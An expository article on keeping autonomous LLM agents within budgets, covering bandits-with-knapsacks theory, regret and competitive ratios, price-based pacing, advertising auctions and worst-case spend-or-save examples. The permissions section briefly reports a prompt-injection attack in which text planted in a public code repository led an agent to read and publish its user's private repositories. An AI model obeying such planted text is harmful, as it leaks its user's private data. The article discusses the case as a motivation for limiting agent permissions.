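# Keeping autonomous agents within limits on spending, compute and permissions

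## Budgets, regret and the decision an agent faces

An autonomous agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, such as calling other models, running code, searching databases and buying services. Most of these actions use limited resources. A model call costs money, running code occupies processors that other jobs need, and many tools require access permission. Whoever deploys the agent therefore sets limits, and the agent has to decide how much to use now and how much to keep for later. The mathematical study of this decision, called online learning with budgets, is older than language-model agents. It comes from problems such as how a shop with limited stock should set prices before it knows what customers will pay.

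*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who has $100 a month for model calls. Coding tasks arrive one at a time, ranging from short fixes to difficult changes across many files. The developer picks a model for each task and learns the exact charge only after the call finishes. If the answer fails, the developer either pays for another try or gives up on the task to save money for the rest of the month. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (Lee and Wong, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a service whose requests share limits on GPU time, tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) and outside spending, so sending one request to the strongest model leaves less for later ones.

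### The round-by-round model

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) gave the problem its standard form. The name combines the one-armed bandit, a slot machine whose payout a player can discover only by playing, with an old puzzle about packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of limited size. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that each action, like an item in the puzzle, has a value (its reward) and a size (its cost), but the agent knows neither in advance.

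There are T rounds. In round t the agent picks an action aₜ from a fixed list, earns a reward rₜ(aₜ) and uses up an amount cₜ(aₜ) of some resource. Over all rounds its use must stay within the budget:

Σₜ cₜ(aₜ) ≤ B

When there are several resources, the agent's use of each is counted against a separate budget, and the process ends when any one budget runs out. The list of actions always includes a null action, which earns no reward and uses no resources. In a model-routing service, the null action can mean declining a request, returning a stored answer or postponing the request.

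The rule for ending the process differs slightly between papers. Badanidiyuru and colleagues stop it when a total exceeds its budget. Qin and colleagues let the call that exceeds the budget finish, and count it if it solves its task. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, switch to the null action as soon as one more action of the highest possible cost could exceed the budget. In theory the choice hardly matters, because it shifts the budget by about one round's cost and the budget covers very many rounds. It matters more for agents, because some models can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response. Qin and colleagues built their method around the danger that a single long answer uses up the remaining budget.

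### A running example

An agent has $3,000 to spend on 10,000 tasks, so its average budget per task, B/T, is 30 cents. For each task it may call a cheap model, which costs 10 cents and solves 50% of tasks, or a strong model, which costs 50 cents and solves 90%. It may also skip the task. A solved task earns a reward of 1, an unsolved one earns 0, and there are no second attempts.

Calling the strong model every time would use up the budget after 6,000 tasks, while calling the cheap one every time would leave $2,000 unspent. The strong model is more likely to solve a given task, but the cheap one solves more tasks per dollar (5 against 1.8), so neither comparison is enough to decide which model to call. The next section works out the best use of the money when the four numbers stay fixed. The agent does not know the success rates at the start, and in harder versions the rates or the costs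 change along the way.

### What the agent sees, and when

How well any rule can do depends first on how rewards and costs are generated. In the stochastic setting, one fixed but unknown distribution generates them in every round, while in the adversarial setting they may change arbitrarily from round to round. Adversarial guarantees hold for every possible sequence of rewards and costs, including those that drift without anyone being hostile. Lee and Wong point out that the mix of requests changes by the hour and with each product release, and that a model update can improve coding while making answers longer and therefore more expensive.

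The agent's problem also depends on when it learns rewards and costs. In one branch of the theory, online resource allocation, the agent sees the reward and cost of every available action before it chooses. Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi (2026) study this setting, where only future requests are uncertain, in *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*. In the other branch, the agent sees the results only after choosing. It then gets either full feedback, which is the reward and cost of every action it could have taken, or bandit feedback, which covers only the action it chose.

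An example from Braverman and colleagues illustrates how much it helps to see a value before deciding. Red and blue balls arrive alternately, T in all, each with a value between 0 and 1. The learner may take half of them (fractions of a ball are allowed), and its total is compared with the total from taking every red ball or every blue one. If the learner sees each value before deciding, it can stay within a constant of the better colour however long the sequence runs. If it must decide before seeing the value, its shortfall can grow in proportion to √T. Suppose a coin flip sets each value to 0 or 1. On average, a learner that can't see the values first then collects at most T/4, while the better colour's total exceeds T/4 by an amount of order √T.

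An agent that calls language models is close to the hard end of this range. It knows the price per token and the length of its prompt, but not how long the response will be or whether it will be right, and it learns nothing about the models it didn't call. Lee and Wong propose running a small share of prompts through all the approved models, which would give full feedback on those prompts. They note that the service would have to pay for these audits too, perhaps from a separate budget.

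### Benchmarks, regret and competitive ratio

Let REW be the total reward the agent collects before it stops, and let OPT be the expected total reward of a benchmark, a strategy chosen with hindsight from some stated class. The agent's regret is

Regret = OPT − E[REW],

where E stands for the average over chance. Regret is sublinear if Regret/T shrinks to zero as T grows. A regret of exactly √T, for instance, would mean 100 tasks lost out of 10,000, or 1%, and 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%.

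Regret depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the best strategy that repeats one action forever, but it is too weak when there is a budget. Slivkins shows why with two actions that each earn 1 per round and draw on separate resources. Each resource has a budget of B, and there are 2B rounds. Either action alone earns B before its resource runs out, while alternating earns 2B. The usual benchmark is therefore the best fixed distribution, which picks each action with the same probability in every round. The best dynamic policy, which may change its choice every round, is a stronger benchmark. In the stochastic setting it gains little over the best fixed distribution. For the adversarial setting, Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018) judged it too strong to compete with in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* and used the best fixed distribution instead.

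Even then no rule achieves sublinear regret in the adversarial setting, as Immorlica and colleagues showed. They measure success by the competitive ratio instead:

Competitive ratio = OPT / E[REW]

A competitive ratio of 1 means that the agent collects as much as the benchmark, and a ratio of 2 means that it collects half as much. Chiefari and colleagues express the same idea as α-regret, α·OPT − REW, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. If α-regret is sublinear, the agent collects roughly a fraction α of the benchmark's reward, for a competitive ratio of 1/α.

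Regret bounds are comparable only if they use comparable benchmarks. Lee and Wong compare their router with a policy that keeps to a steady rate of use and may not borrow budget from distant periods. They warn that their guarantee does not cover comparisons with an unrestricted policy that has perfect foresight. A router can therefore have small regret by their measure and still perform much worse than was possible.

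### Why a budget makes learning harder

In an ordinary bandit problem, a bad choice reduces the reward only in the round in which the agent makes it. When the agent has a budget, a bad choice can also reduce later rewards, because the money spent on it is no longer available.

Under a budget, trial and error uses up money the agent could spend on later calls. In the running example, 100 trial calls to the strong model cost $50, as much as 500 calls to the cheap one, and still leave the strong model's success rate uncertain by about three percentage points. Badanidiyuru and colleagues add that exploring also harms later rounds and that, because costs are random, the agent cannot know beforehand how large the harm will be.

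A budget also makes it harder to change strategy. Suppose one strategy calls the strong model on the first 6,000 tasks and then stops, while another skips the first 4,000 tasks and calls the strong model on the rest. Each spends $3,000. If an agent follows the first strategy and then discovers that the late tasks are the valuable ones, it has no money left to call the strong model on them. Braverman and colleagues make the general point that an agent can exceed its budget by switching between the strategies it learns from, even if each of them stays within the budget.

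Even an agent that sees every current reward and cost has to guess whether a better use of the money lies ahead. Researchers call this the spend-or-save dilemma. In the stochastic setting, the past is a fair sample of the future, so an agent can learn when to spend and when to save. It cannot learn this in the adversarial setting, which leads to the impossibility result of Immorlica and colleagues.

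### Measuring overruns

The budgets discussed so far are hard limits, but many limits are softer. *Online LLM Selection via Constrained Bandits with Time-Varying Demand* (Huang, Liu and Xu, 2026) studies a service with one limit of each kind. All model calls stop once the service has spent its money budget, but the service may occasionally miss its promise to finish some fraction of tasks before a deadline. For soft limits, theorists report both the regret and the constraint violation.

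Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, writes the overspend in round t as vₜ, the amount used minus that round's allowance. With an allowance of 30 cents, a call to the strong model gives vₜ = +20 cents and a call to the cheap one −20 cents. These can add up in three ways, where [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

| Measure | Formula | Value for −1, +1, −1, +1, … over T rounds (T even) |
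| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal violation | [Σₜ vₜ]₊ | 0 |
| Budget violation | largest sum of vₜ over any run of consecutive rounds, or 0 if none is positive | 1 |
| Hard violation | Σₜ [vₜ]₊ | T/2 |

Terminal violation depends only on the final total, so early savings can hide later overspending. Hard violation counts every overspend without subtracting savings. Aggarwal interprets budget violation as the size of the reserve needed to cover all overspending, if later savings refill the reserve but never above its starting level, as with a credit line.

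The right measure depends on what the limit is for. Totals suit a monthly allowance, while hard violation suits a rule that no task may ever cost more than 30 cents. In the running example, that rule would ban the strong model outright. Several papers use "cumulative constraint violation" for what Aggarwal calls hard violation, so their definitions need checking before their bounds are compared.

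### Money, compute and permissions

Money fits the model best because spending uses it up and it is not replenished within the period. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for developers who pay to use the company's Claude models, lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 for its three standard tiers. Once a customer reaches the cap, the service refuses further requests until the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit. The money spent on a wasted call cannot be recovered, but the loss is limited to the price of that call.

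Compute can behave like money, as when a firm has bought a fixed number of processor hours, but more often it is a flow. The same Anthropic page also lists limits on requests and tokens per minute, and this capacity refills continuously up to a maximum. Once capacity is full, an agent saves nothing more by holding back, and an agent that overuses its share mostly has to wait. Chiefari and colleagues extend the model to such resources by allowing negative costs. A server that ends a task regains memory and processor capacity, for example, and the null action can restore part of the budget instead of only preserving it.

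Permissions are hard to budget because using them does not use them up. An agent can read a thousand files and still hold the same right to read them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, therefore treat authority as something an agent holds over time, and they propose to charge for it by the minute. An owner can withdraw a permission at once, but what the agent has already read stays in its working context. The harm also need not be proportional to the amount of use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which text planted in a public code repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. Unlike overspending, a leak of that kind cannot be offset by later savings.

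There are six main ways to keep an agent within its limits. The agent can learn how much reward a unit of budget is worth and take only actions that earn at least that much for each unit they use. It can follow a rule that guarantees some fraction of the benchmark's reward even in the worst case. It can follow a spending plan, fixed in advance, that sets how much to use in each round. It can tolerate small overruns, so long as their total stays small compared with the number of rounds. Software outside the agent can impose a hard cap and refuse any action that would exceed it. Or the agent can itself track how much of its budget remains and judge, task by task, when to economise.

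## Learning a price for the budget when conditions are stable

Suppose that the agent in the running example already knows both success rates. Finding the best use of its $3,000 is then a linear program: the agent maximises one weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Let x be the share of tasks that it gives to the cheap model and y the share that it gives to the strong one. It skips the rest. The program is

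maximise 10,000 × (0.5x + 0.9y)

subject to 0.10x + 0.50y ≤ 0.30, x + y ≤ 1, and x, y ≥ 0.

The solution is x = y = ½. Half the calls cost 10 cents and half cost 50, which averages exactly 30 cents per task. The agent solves 70% of the tasks, or 7,000, compared with 5,400 using only the strong model and 5,000 using only the cheap one.

### What a dollar is worth

An agent that gives every task to the cheap model spends $1,000. Moving a task to the strong model costs 40 cents more and adds 0.4 of a solved task on average, so the price λ of the budget is one solved task per extra dollar.

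The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the price. At λ = 1, the cheap model is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the strong model is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so both beat skipping, which is worth 0. At a lower price, the agent uses the strong model on every task and runs out of money early, while at a price between 1 and 5 it always uses the cheap model and leaves money unspent.

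The price depends on how scarce money is. With less than $1,000, the agent cannot afford even the cheap model on every task, so an extra dollar pays for ten more cheap calls, which solve five more tasks. With more than $5,000, it can use the strong model on every task, and an extra dollar solves no more tasks. Choosing by success rate is therefore right when the price is 0, and choosing by solved tasks per dollar is right when the money runs out before the tasks do, but neither condition holds at $3,000.

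The main advantage of a price is that it reduces one large problem about 10,000 tasks to a small comparison for each task. This helps most when tasks differ. On a short fix, the cheap model might succeed 85% of the time and the strong one 95%. At a price of one solved task per dollar, the strong model's extra 40 cents is worth 0.40 solved tasks but gains only 0.10, so the agent should call the cheap model. On a difficult change with success rates of 10% and 80%, the gain is 0.70, so the strong model is worth its cost. The agent does not have to work out which later tasks will need the money, because the price already accounts for their value. Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe follow-up work that extends their model to tasks that differ in ways the agent can see, with regret that still grows only as √T.

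### Why a mixture wins, and why nothing beats it

Money and tasks are both limited in the example. Using only the strong model spends all the money and leaves 4,000 tasks untouched, while using only the cheap model gets through every task and leaves $2,000 unspent. Only a mixture uses up both. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal mixture with no more actions than there are limited resources, counting time as a resource. An agent with a single money budget and twenty models therefore needs at most two of them. If tasks never ran out, one model would be enough, and in the example it would be the cheap one.

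Their proof that no policy can beat the linear program also uses prices. Tasks are limited, so each chance to attempt one has a price too. In the example it is 0.4, which is a call's average reward minus the value of the money it spends. At the start the agent holds resources worth 3,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 0.4 = 7,000 solved tasks. A cheap call earns 0.5 on average and uses up 10 cents and one task, together worth 0.5. A strong call earns 0.9 on average and uses up resources worth 0.9. Skipping a task earns nothing and uses up 0.4. The rewards collected so far plus the value of the remaining resources therefore never rise on average, even if the agent adapts its choices to earlier results. Since this total starts at 7,000, no policy can solve more than 7,000 tasks on average.

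This accounting also shows where each loss comes from. The agent that calls only the strong model wastes 4,000 tasks worth 0.4 each, so it falls short by 1,600. The agent that calls only the cheap model wastes $2,000, so it falls short by 2,000.

### Learning the price from spending

In practice the agent knows neither the success rates nor the right price. Immorlica and colleagues turned the task of learning both into a game, LagrangeBwK, in which two learning algorithms play against each other for T rounds. The action learner picks actions to make the payoff

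r + λ(B/T − c)

as large as possible, and the price learner sets λ to make it as small as possible. When the agent spends more than its average allowance B/T, the bracket is negative, so a higher λ lowers the payoff. When the agent spends less, a lower λ does.

A simple price learner moves λ a little after every round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − B/T))

Here η is the step size, which sets how strongly each round's spending moves the price. Take η = 0.5, with costs in dollars. A strong call overspends the allowance by 20 cents and raises the price by 0.10, and a cheap call lowers it by the same amount. Suppose for the moment that the action learner has already estimated the success rates correctly and that the price starts at 0.85:

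| Round | Price λ | Strong: 0.9 − 0.5λ | Cheap: 0.5 − 0.1λ | Model called | New price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.415 | strong | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.405 | strong | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.375 | 0.395 | cheap | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.425 | 0.405 | strong | 1.05 |

(The table omits the term λB/T, which is the same for every action.) From round 2 on, the agent alternates between the two models. This is the solution of the linear program, and the agent reaches it without anyone having to solve the program.

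The rule controls spending because the price λ tracks the total overspend. As long as λ stays above zero, its total change equals η times that overspend. In the table, the price has risen by 0.20 after two rounds, so the agent has overspent by 0.20/0.5 = 40 cents. If the price has an upper limit, the total overspend does too.

The results depend heavily on the step size, η. With η = 0.0001, the price barely moves before the money runs out, and the agent solves 5,400 tasks, the same as with no price. With η = 50, one strong call pushes the price so high that even a cheap call is not worth making. The agent skips the next task, the price falls back to zero, and the cycle repeats, so the agent solves 4,500 tasks. When costs vary at random, a large step also makes the price fluctuate with them, so theorists usually choose a step of about 1/√T, here 0.01. With that step and a starting price of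 zero, the agent would overspend by $100 on the first 500 tasks and run out of money about 333 tasks before the end, losing 133 solved tasks out of 7,000.

The original LagrangeBwK differs in one detail. Its price learner picks a resource in each round, money or time, and the payoff is r + 1 − (T/B)c, where c is the use of the resource it picked. Every action uses B/T of the time resource, so picking time leaves just the reward r. With the example's numbers, the expected payoffs are:

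| | Price learner picks time | Price learner picks money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap model | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| Strong model | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Skip | 0 | 1.00 |

In equilibrium, where neither learner can gain by changing its play, the action learner splits its calls equally and the price learner picks money 30% of the time. The payoff is 0.7, the success rate that the linear program achieves. Picking money 30% of the time corresponds to a price of 0.3 × T/B, which is again one solved task per dollar.

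Immorlica and colleagues rely on the known fact that, in repeated games of this kind, the learners' average play is close to an equilibrium if each has small regret. Either learner can therefore be any algorithm with a suitable regret guarantee, so designers can take a method built for ordinary bandits and adapt it to work within a budget. In the standard version the action learner is EXP3.P, which chooses actions with high estimated payoffs more often but still tries the others. The price learner's task is easier because, after each call, it can compute the payoff for either resource from what the call used.

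### What the learning costs

The action learner still has to find out how good each model is, and it pays for every trial. The algorithms of Badanidiyuru and colleagues handle this with margins of error. Their primal-dual algorithm assumes the highest reward and the lowest cost that are plausible given the calls so far, and picks the action with the most reward per unit of priced cost. A model with few calls has a wide margin and looks attractive, so the agent tries it, and the margin shrinks. This algorithm has regret of at most

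Õ(√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B)),

where K is the number of actions and Õ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The formula measures the budget in units of the largest possible cost of one action. When B grows in proportion to T, the bound becomes Õ(√(KT)). In the running example K is 3, counting the null action, and √30,000 is about 173 tasks, or 2.5% of 7,000. The longer formula gives about 300. Neither figure is a forecast, since both omit the constants and logarithms.

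No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show this with a set of actions that all earn the same reward and randomly use either one unit of a resource or none. One action uses slightly less on average than the others. An agent would face this problem if it had to choose among several equally good models, one of which wrote slightly shorter answers. Detecting a difference of size ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, so a difference of about 1/√T goes undetected for nearly the whole period, and an agent that misses it for T rounds uses about T × 1/√T = √T extra units of the resource.

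The bound for LagrangeBwK is O((T/B)·√(TK log T)), omitting minor terms. It matches the best possible rate when both the budget and the benchmark grow in proportion to T, but it is weaker for small budgets and becomes useless once B falls to around √T. Immorlica and colleagues accept this weakness because the analysis is much simpler and other learners can be plugged in.

*Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst Case* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2021) bounds the number of tasks that do badly, not only the total loss. It studies UcbBwK, an algorithm by Agrawal and Devanur that solves the linear program again in each round, using optimistic estimates and a slightly reduced budget. When the budget grows with T, the expected reward falls more than ε below the benchmark's average in at most Õ(K/ε²) rounds. For K = 3 actions and ε = 0.05, that is about 1,200 tasks, again before constants and logarithms,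 however long the agent runs. If each task comes from a different user, nearly all users of a long-running service get close to the average the benchmark would give them.

### When the loss is much smaller

In an ordinary bandit problem with one clearly best action, a learner can achieve regret that grows only with log T. Sankararaman and Slivkins show that this is still possible with a budget when only one resource besides time is limited and the best mixture contains a single action, possibly combined with skipping.

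The running example meets these conditions if the agent has only $500. A dollar is then worth five solved tasks, and the best plan is to call the cheap model on half the tasks and skip the rest. A call to the strong model solves 0.9 tasks on average but uses money worth 2.5 solved tasks, a loss of 1.6. The agent needs roughly (log T)/1.6² strong calls to learn this, so it loses about (log T)/1.6, or 6 solved tasks, in total. The constant in the theorem is 48, so the guaranteed bound on the loss is in the hundreds, and the advantage over √T only appears with many more tasks.

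With $3,000, the best mixture contains two models and the result does not apply. For problems of this kind, Sankararaman and Slivkins construct two close variants whose average costs differ by about 1/√T. No algorithm can tell them apart in time, so every algorithm must lose on the order of √T on at least one of them. Their construction depends on random costs. *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (Flajolet and Jaillet, 2015) obtains logarithmic regret for any number of budgets when each action has a fixed cost. That covers the running example, where calls cost exactly 10 and 50 cents, but not an agent that pays by the token for answers of unpredictable length.

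Flajolet and Jaillet also prove a logarithmic bound for time plus one budget with random costs, under a technical condition. Sankararaman and Slivkins point out that this condition implicitly requires a single best action, and that the algorithm needs a number the agent would not normally know. The bound also grows with the fourth power of 1/c, where c is the smallest average cost of any action. If the cheapest action costs on average a fifth of the largest possible cost, this factor is 625.

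### Adaptive pacing in advertising auctions

In practice, price-based pacing is used mainly in advertising. Online platforms auction ad space one page view at a time, and an advertiser with a fixed budget may take part in thousands of auctions a day. In *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (2019), Balseiro and Gur introduced adaptive pacing for advertisers who don't know what future page views will be worth to them or how their competitors will bid.

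*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the algorithm. In each round the bidder sees the value v of the page view, bids v/(1 + μ), and pays some amount z, which is zero if it loses. It then updates μ by the rule for λ given above, with z as the cost, and keeps μ below a fixed maximum. The natural setting is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Winning at a price p brings a profit of v − p and uses up p of the budget, so it is worthwhile when v − p is at least μp, which means p is at most v/(1 + μ). A bidder that bids exactly this amount wins all the worthwhile auctions and no others, without knowing p in advance.

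Suppose a bidder has a target of 30 cents per auction, a step size of 0.5 and μ = 1, so it bids $1 for a view worth $2. If it wins and pays 80 cents, μ rises to 1.25 and its next bid for such a view is 89 cents. If it loses, μ falls to 0.85 and the next bid is $1.08. A win at 20 cents, below the target, would also raise the next bid, so a Stanford Graduate School of Business article for general readers is not quite right to describe the method as bidding less after a win and more after a loss.

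When competing bids come from a stable distribution, Balseiro and Gur obtain regret of order √T in second-price auctions, under some technical assumptions. Gaitonde and colleagues cover many more auction types, with a weaker bound of order T^(3/4) against the best fixed multiplier. In their simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing, regret grew more slowly than T^(3/5), even though all bidders used the algorithm at once and so kept changing one another's conditions. They also prove that when every bidder paces this way, the allocation has on average at least half the best achievable value, minus an error term that grows roughly as √T, even if the bids never settle down. Value here is measured by what advertisers would be willing to pay within their budgets.

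The method is less well suited to first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids and so have a reason to bid below value even with unlimited money. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) notes that a simple multiplier is not the optimal strategy in these auctions.

Automated bidding is nearly universal on mature advertising platforms, according to Gaitonde and colleagues, but this exact update rule is not. Microsoft's *adaptive pacing* documentation describes a multiplier that the platform adjusts to keep spending close to an ideal curve over the day. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) covers the price update alongside several other common methods, including throttling, or entering only a fraction of the auctions, and the feedback controllers that engineers also use to regulate machinery.

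An agent that calls language models has a harder problem than an advertiser. The advertiser sees the value of each page view before it bids, so it only has to learn the price. It also never pays more than its bid, so it can cap the cost of each round in advance. The agent knows neither the value nor the exact cost of a call before making it.

### Small budgets and short stable periods

The guarantees above need a budget that is large relative to the cost of a single action. The table applies the longer regret formula to smaller versions of the running example, with the same 30 cents per task. It measures B in strong calls, so a budget of $3,000 is 6,000 calls.

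| Budget | Tasks | Benchmark (tasks solved) | √(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B) | Share of benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | over 100% |
| $30 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| $300 | 1,000 | 700 | 95 | 14% |
| $3,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 301 | 4% |

For the $3 budget, the formula exceeds the benchmark, so it guarantees nothing. Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved a matching lower bound of order min(OPT, OPT·√(K/B) + √(K·OPT)), so with a budget this small every algorithm loses a fixed fraction of the benchmark on some problem. The loss also grows with the number of models. With twenty models and a null action, the figure for the $300 budget rises from 14% to 36%. These are worst cases for an agent that starts with no knowledge, and one that starts with good estimates from earlier jobs can do much better.

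The agent also has to know how many tasks are coming, because the rule steers its spending towards B/T. Suppose 20,000 tasks arrive and the agent expects 10,000. It spends 30 cents per task, solves about 7,000 of the first 10,000, and has nothing left for the others. If it had expected 20,000, it would have called the strong model on an eighth of the tasks and the cheap one on the rest, and solved 11,000. The right price is one solved task per dollar for either number of tasks, so the whole loss comes from the wrong target for spending per task.

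All the regret bounds for learning agents with K actions assume the stochastic setting. If the distribution changes, a price learned early can be wrong later. Flajolet and Jaillet acknowledge that the assumption holds only briefly in advertising auctions, but argue that a short stable period is long enough to learn in because so many auctions take place each second. Most agents act far more slowly. An agent that handles ten thousand tasks a month handles about 14 an hour, so if the mix of tasks changes hourly, each stable period contains about as few tasks as the ten-task case in the table.

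## Protecting against the worst case when conditions change

When conditions change too quickly for learning to work, one option is to require a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of rewards and costs. Such a guarantee needs no forecast, and unexpected changes cannot invalidate it. But it must also cover the hardest sequences, and on some of those every rule falls well short of the benchmark.

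### Spend or save

Immorlica and colleagues show why with a small example. An agent has 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500 units. In each round it can act, which costs 1 unit, or skip. During the first 500 rounds, acting earns ½. During the last 500, it earns either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, and the agent does not know which until then. A developer faces a similar choice when routine tasks fill the first half of the month and a product launch may go ahead in the second.

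The benchmark is the best fixed distribution. If the late rounds earn nothing, the best distribution is to act in every round until the budget runs out halfway, which earns 500 × ½ = 250. If the late rounds earn 1, the best distribution is to act with probability ½ in every round, which earns about 250 × ½ + 250 × 1 = 375.

Let x be the amount the agent spends in the first half. The agent has to choose x without knowing which case it is in, because the first 500 rounds are identical in both. If the late rounds earn nothing, it collects x/2. If they earn 1, it spends the rest of its budget on them and collects x/2 + (500 − x), which equals 500 − x/2.

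| Spent early (x) | Reward if late rounds earn 0 | Ratio to 250 | Reward if late rounds earn 1 | Ratio to 375 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 125 | 2.00 | 375 | 1.00 |
| 375 | 187.5 | 1.33 | 312.5 | 1.20 |
| 400 | 200 | 1.25 | 300 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 250 | 1.00 | 250 | 1.50 |

The best split makes the two competitive ratios equal:

250 / (x/2) = 375 / (500 − x/2), so x = 400.

The agent then collects 200 or 300, and the ratio is 5/4 in both futures. Spending less early worsens the first ratio, and spending more worsens the second. Choosing x at random does not help, because the average reward depends only on the average of x.

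The same numbers rule out sublinear regret. The agent's regret is 250 − x/2 in one future and x/2 − 125 in the other. These add up to 125 for any x, so one of them is at least 62.5. With T rounds and a budget of T/2, the sum is T/8 and the larger regret is at least T/16, so regret per round in that future is at least 1/16 however large T is.

Immorlica and colleagues point out that this loss occurs even if the agent sees every round's rewards and costs before choosing, so it isn't caused by having to learn them. A similar impossibility holds for limits that apply only to average use. The dilemma disappears when the agent cannot save resources for later. Immorlica and colleagues mention a version with a single resource and no separate limit on time, in which every action uses up some of the resource. Sublinear regret is possible there even when rewards and costs change arbitrarily.

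### Why the ratio grows with log T

A ratio of 5/4 would be tolerable, but the agent may face the same choice many times. Immorlica and colleagues divide the T rounds into T/B phases of B rounds each, so the budget is just enough to act throughout one phase. Acting earns B/T in the first phase, 2B/T in the second, and so on, up to 1 in the last. After any phase, the rewards may drop to zero permanently. With two phases, this is the example above.

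Suppose an agent has a budget of 500 for ten phases, and the reward per action rises steadily from 0.1 in the first phase to 1 in the last. If rewards stop after phase τ, the benchmark spreads its budget evenly over the first τ phases and collects 25(τ + 1). The agent can't do this because it doesn't know τ. If it spends heavily now, it will have little left when actions are worth more, but if it waits, the rewards may vanish.

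As before, the best the agent can do is to equalise its ratio over all the possible futures. Immorlica and colleagues work out that it should then spend 1/(2j) times as much in phase j as it spent in the first phase. In the example that means about 255 units in phase 1, 64 in phase 2, 42 in phase 3 and only 13 in phase 10. The agent ends up with a little over half of the benchmark's reward wherever the rewards stop, for a ratio of 1.96. For n phases, their equations give a ratio of

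½ (1 + H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

The ratio is 1.25 for two phases, 3.1 for a hundred and 4.2 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of phases adds about 1.15, so the ratio grows with the logarithm of T/B. When the budget B is much smaller than the number of rounds T (of order √T, say), log(T/B) is proportional to log T, so the best possible ratio grows at least in proportion to log T (a lower bound of Ω(log T)). When the budget is a fixed share of T, the number of phases is also fixed, and the construction no longer rules out a constant ratio.

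### Guessing the benchmark's value

The algorithm that Immorlica and colleagues built to match this bound is LagrangeBwK with one change. In the adversarial setting, past spending is a poor guide to what money will be worth, so the algorithm guesses the benchmark's total reward and derives the price from the guess. With a single money budget, the price stays fixed for the whole run. If the guess is g, the price is

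λ = g / (2B),

half of the average reward that the benchmark would earn per unit of budget if the guess were right.

The case where g equals OPT and the action learner's regret is negligible shows why half is a good choice. If the agent runs out of money, it has spent B units and been charged λB = OPT/2. It could have skipped every round for a payoff of zero, so the learner must have earned at least as much as it was charged. If the money lasts, the learner must have done about as well as the benchmark's mixture would have done at this price. That mixture earns OPT and pays at most λB, which again leaves at least OPT/2. In both cases, the agent collects about half of the benchmark's reward without knowing anything about the order in which rewards arrive.

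In the running example, the benchmark solves 7,000 tasks with $3,000, so the right guess gives a price of 1.17 solved tasks per dollar. At that price, the cheap model is worth 0.38 and the strong one 0.32, so the agent calls the cheap model every time. It solves 5,000 tasks, more than the promised 3,500 but well below 7,000. It leaves $2,000 unspent because the rule holds money back for opportunities that never come in this example.

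The log T factor comes from guessing g. The algorithm picks g at random between √T and T, with the same chance of landing in each doubling of the value. For T = 10,000, the range from 100 to 10,000 covers between six and seven doublings, so the guess is about right roughly one time in seven. If the guess is too low, the agent accepts poor opportunities early and earns only about g/2 before the money runs out. If it is too high by more than a factor of two, the agent may turn down almost everything, and no reward is guaranteed. Averaged over all guesses, an agent with one money budget collects at least about OPT/ln T. For 10,000 tasks, that is 11% of the benchmark, before subtracting the reward lost while learning.

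A guarantee that holds only on average over guesses gives little protection to someone who runs the agent once. Immorlica and colleagues therefore give a more complicated version that starts with a low guess and raises it as evidence comes in, setting aside part of the budget for each new attempt. It achieves a ratio of the same order with high probability. An operator who knows the benchmark's value to within a factor of two, perhaps from earlier months, needs neither method and can set the price directly.

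With d resources, the original ratio is of order d · log T. Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks*, reduced it to order log d · log T and proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower order. With 100 limits, the factor d = 100 becomes log d, which is about 5. If the benchmark's value is known, the ratio falls to order log d.

The method combines the use of each resource into a single penalty that rises fastest for the most heavily used resources. The penalty is a smoothed version of the highest total use of any one resource, because minimising the highest total alone can lead to poor choices. Suppose one action uses 0.99 units of every resource and another uses 1 unit of a single resource chosen at random. A rule that minimises the highest total would begin with the first action because its highest total is 0.01 lower, and would go on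 to use up every resource at once.

### A constant fraction, and the best of both worlds

Many operators increase the budget with the workload, so B/T stays roughly constant. For this case, Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2023), in *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks*, proved a competitive ratio of 1/ρ, which does not grow with T. Here ρ is the average budget per round divided by the highest possible cost of one action. In the running example ρ = 30/50 = 0.6, so the ratio is 5/3 and the agent collects at least 60% of the benchmark's reward, less a term of order √T.

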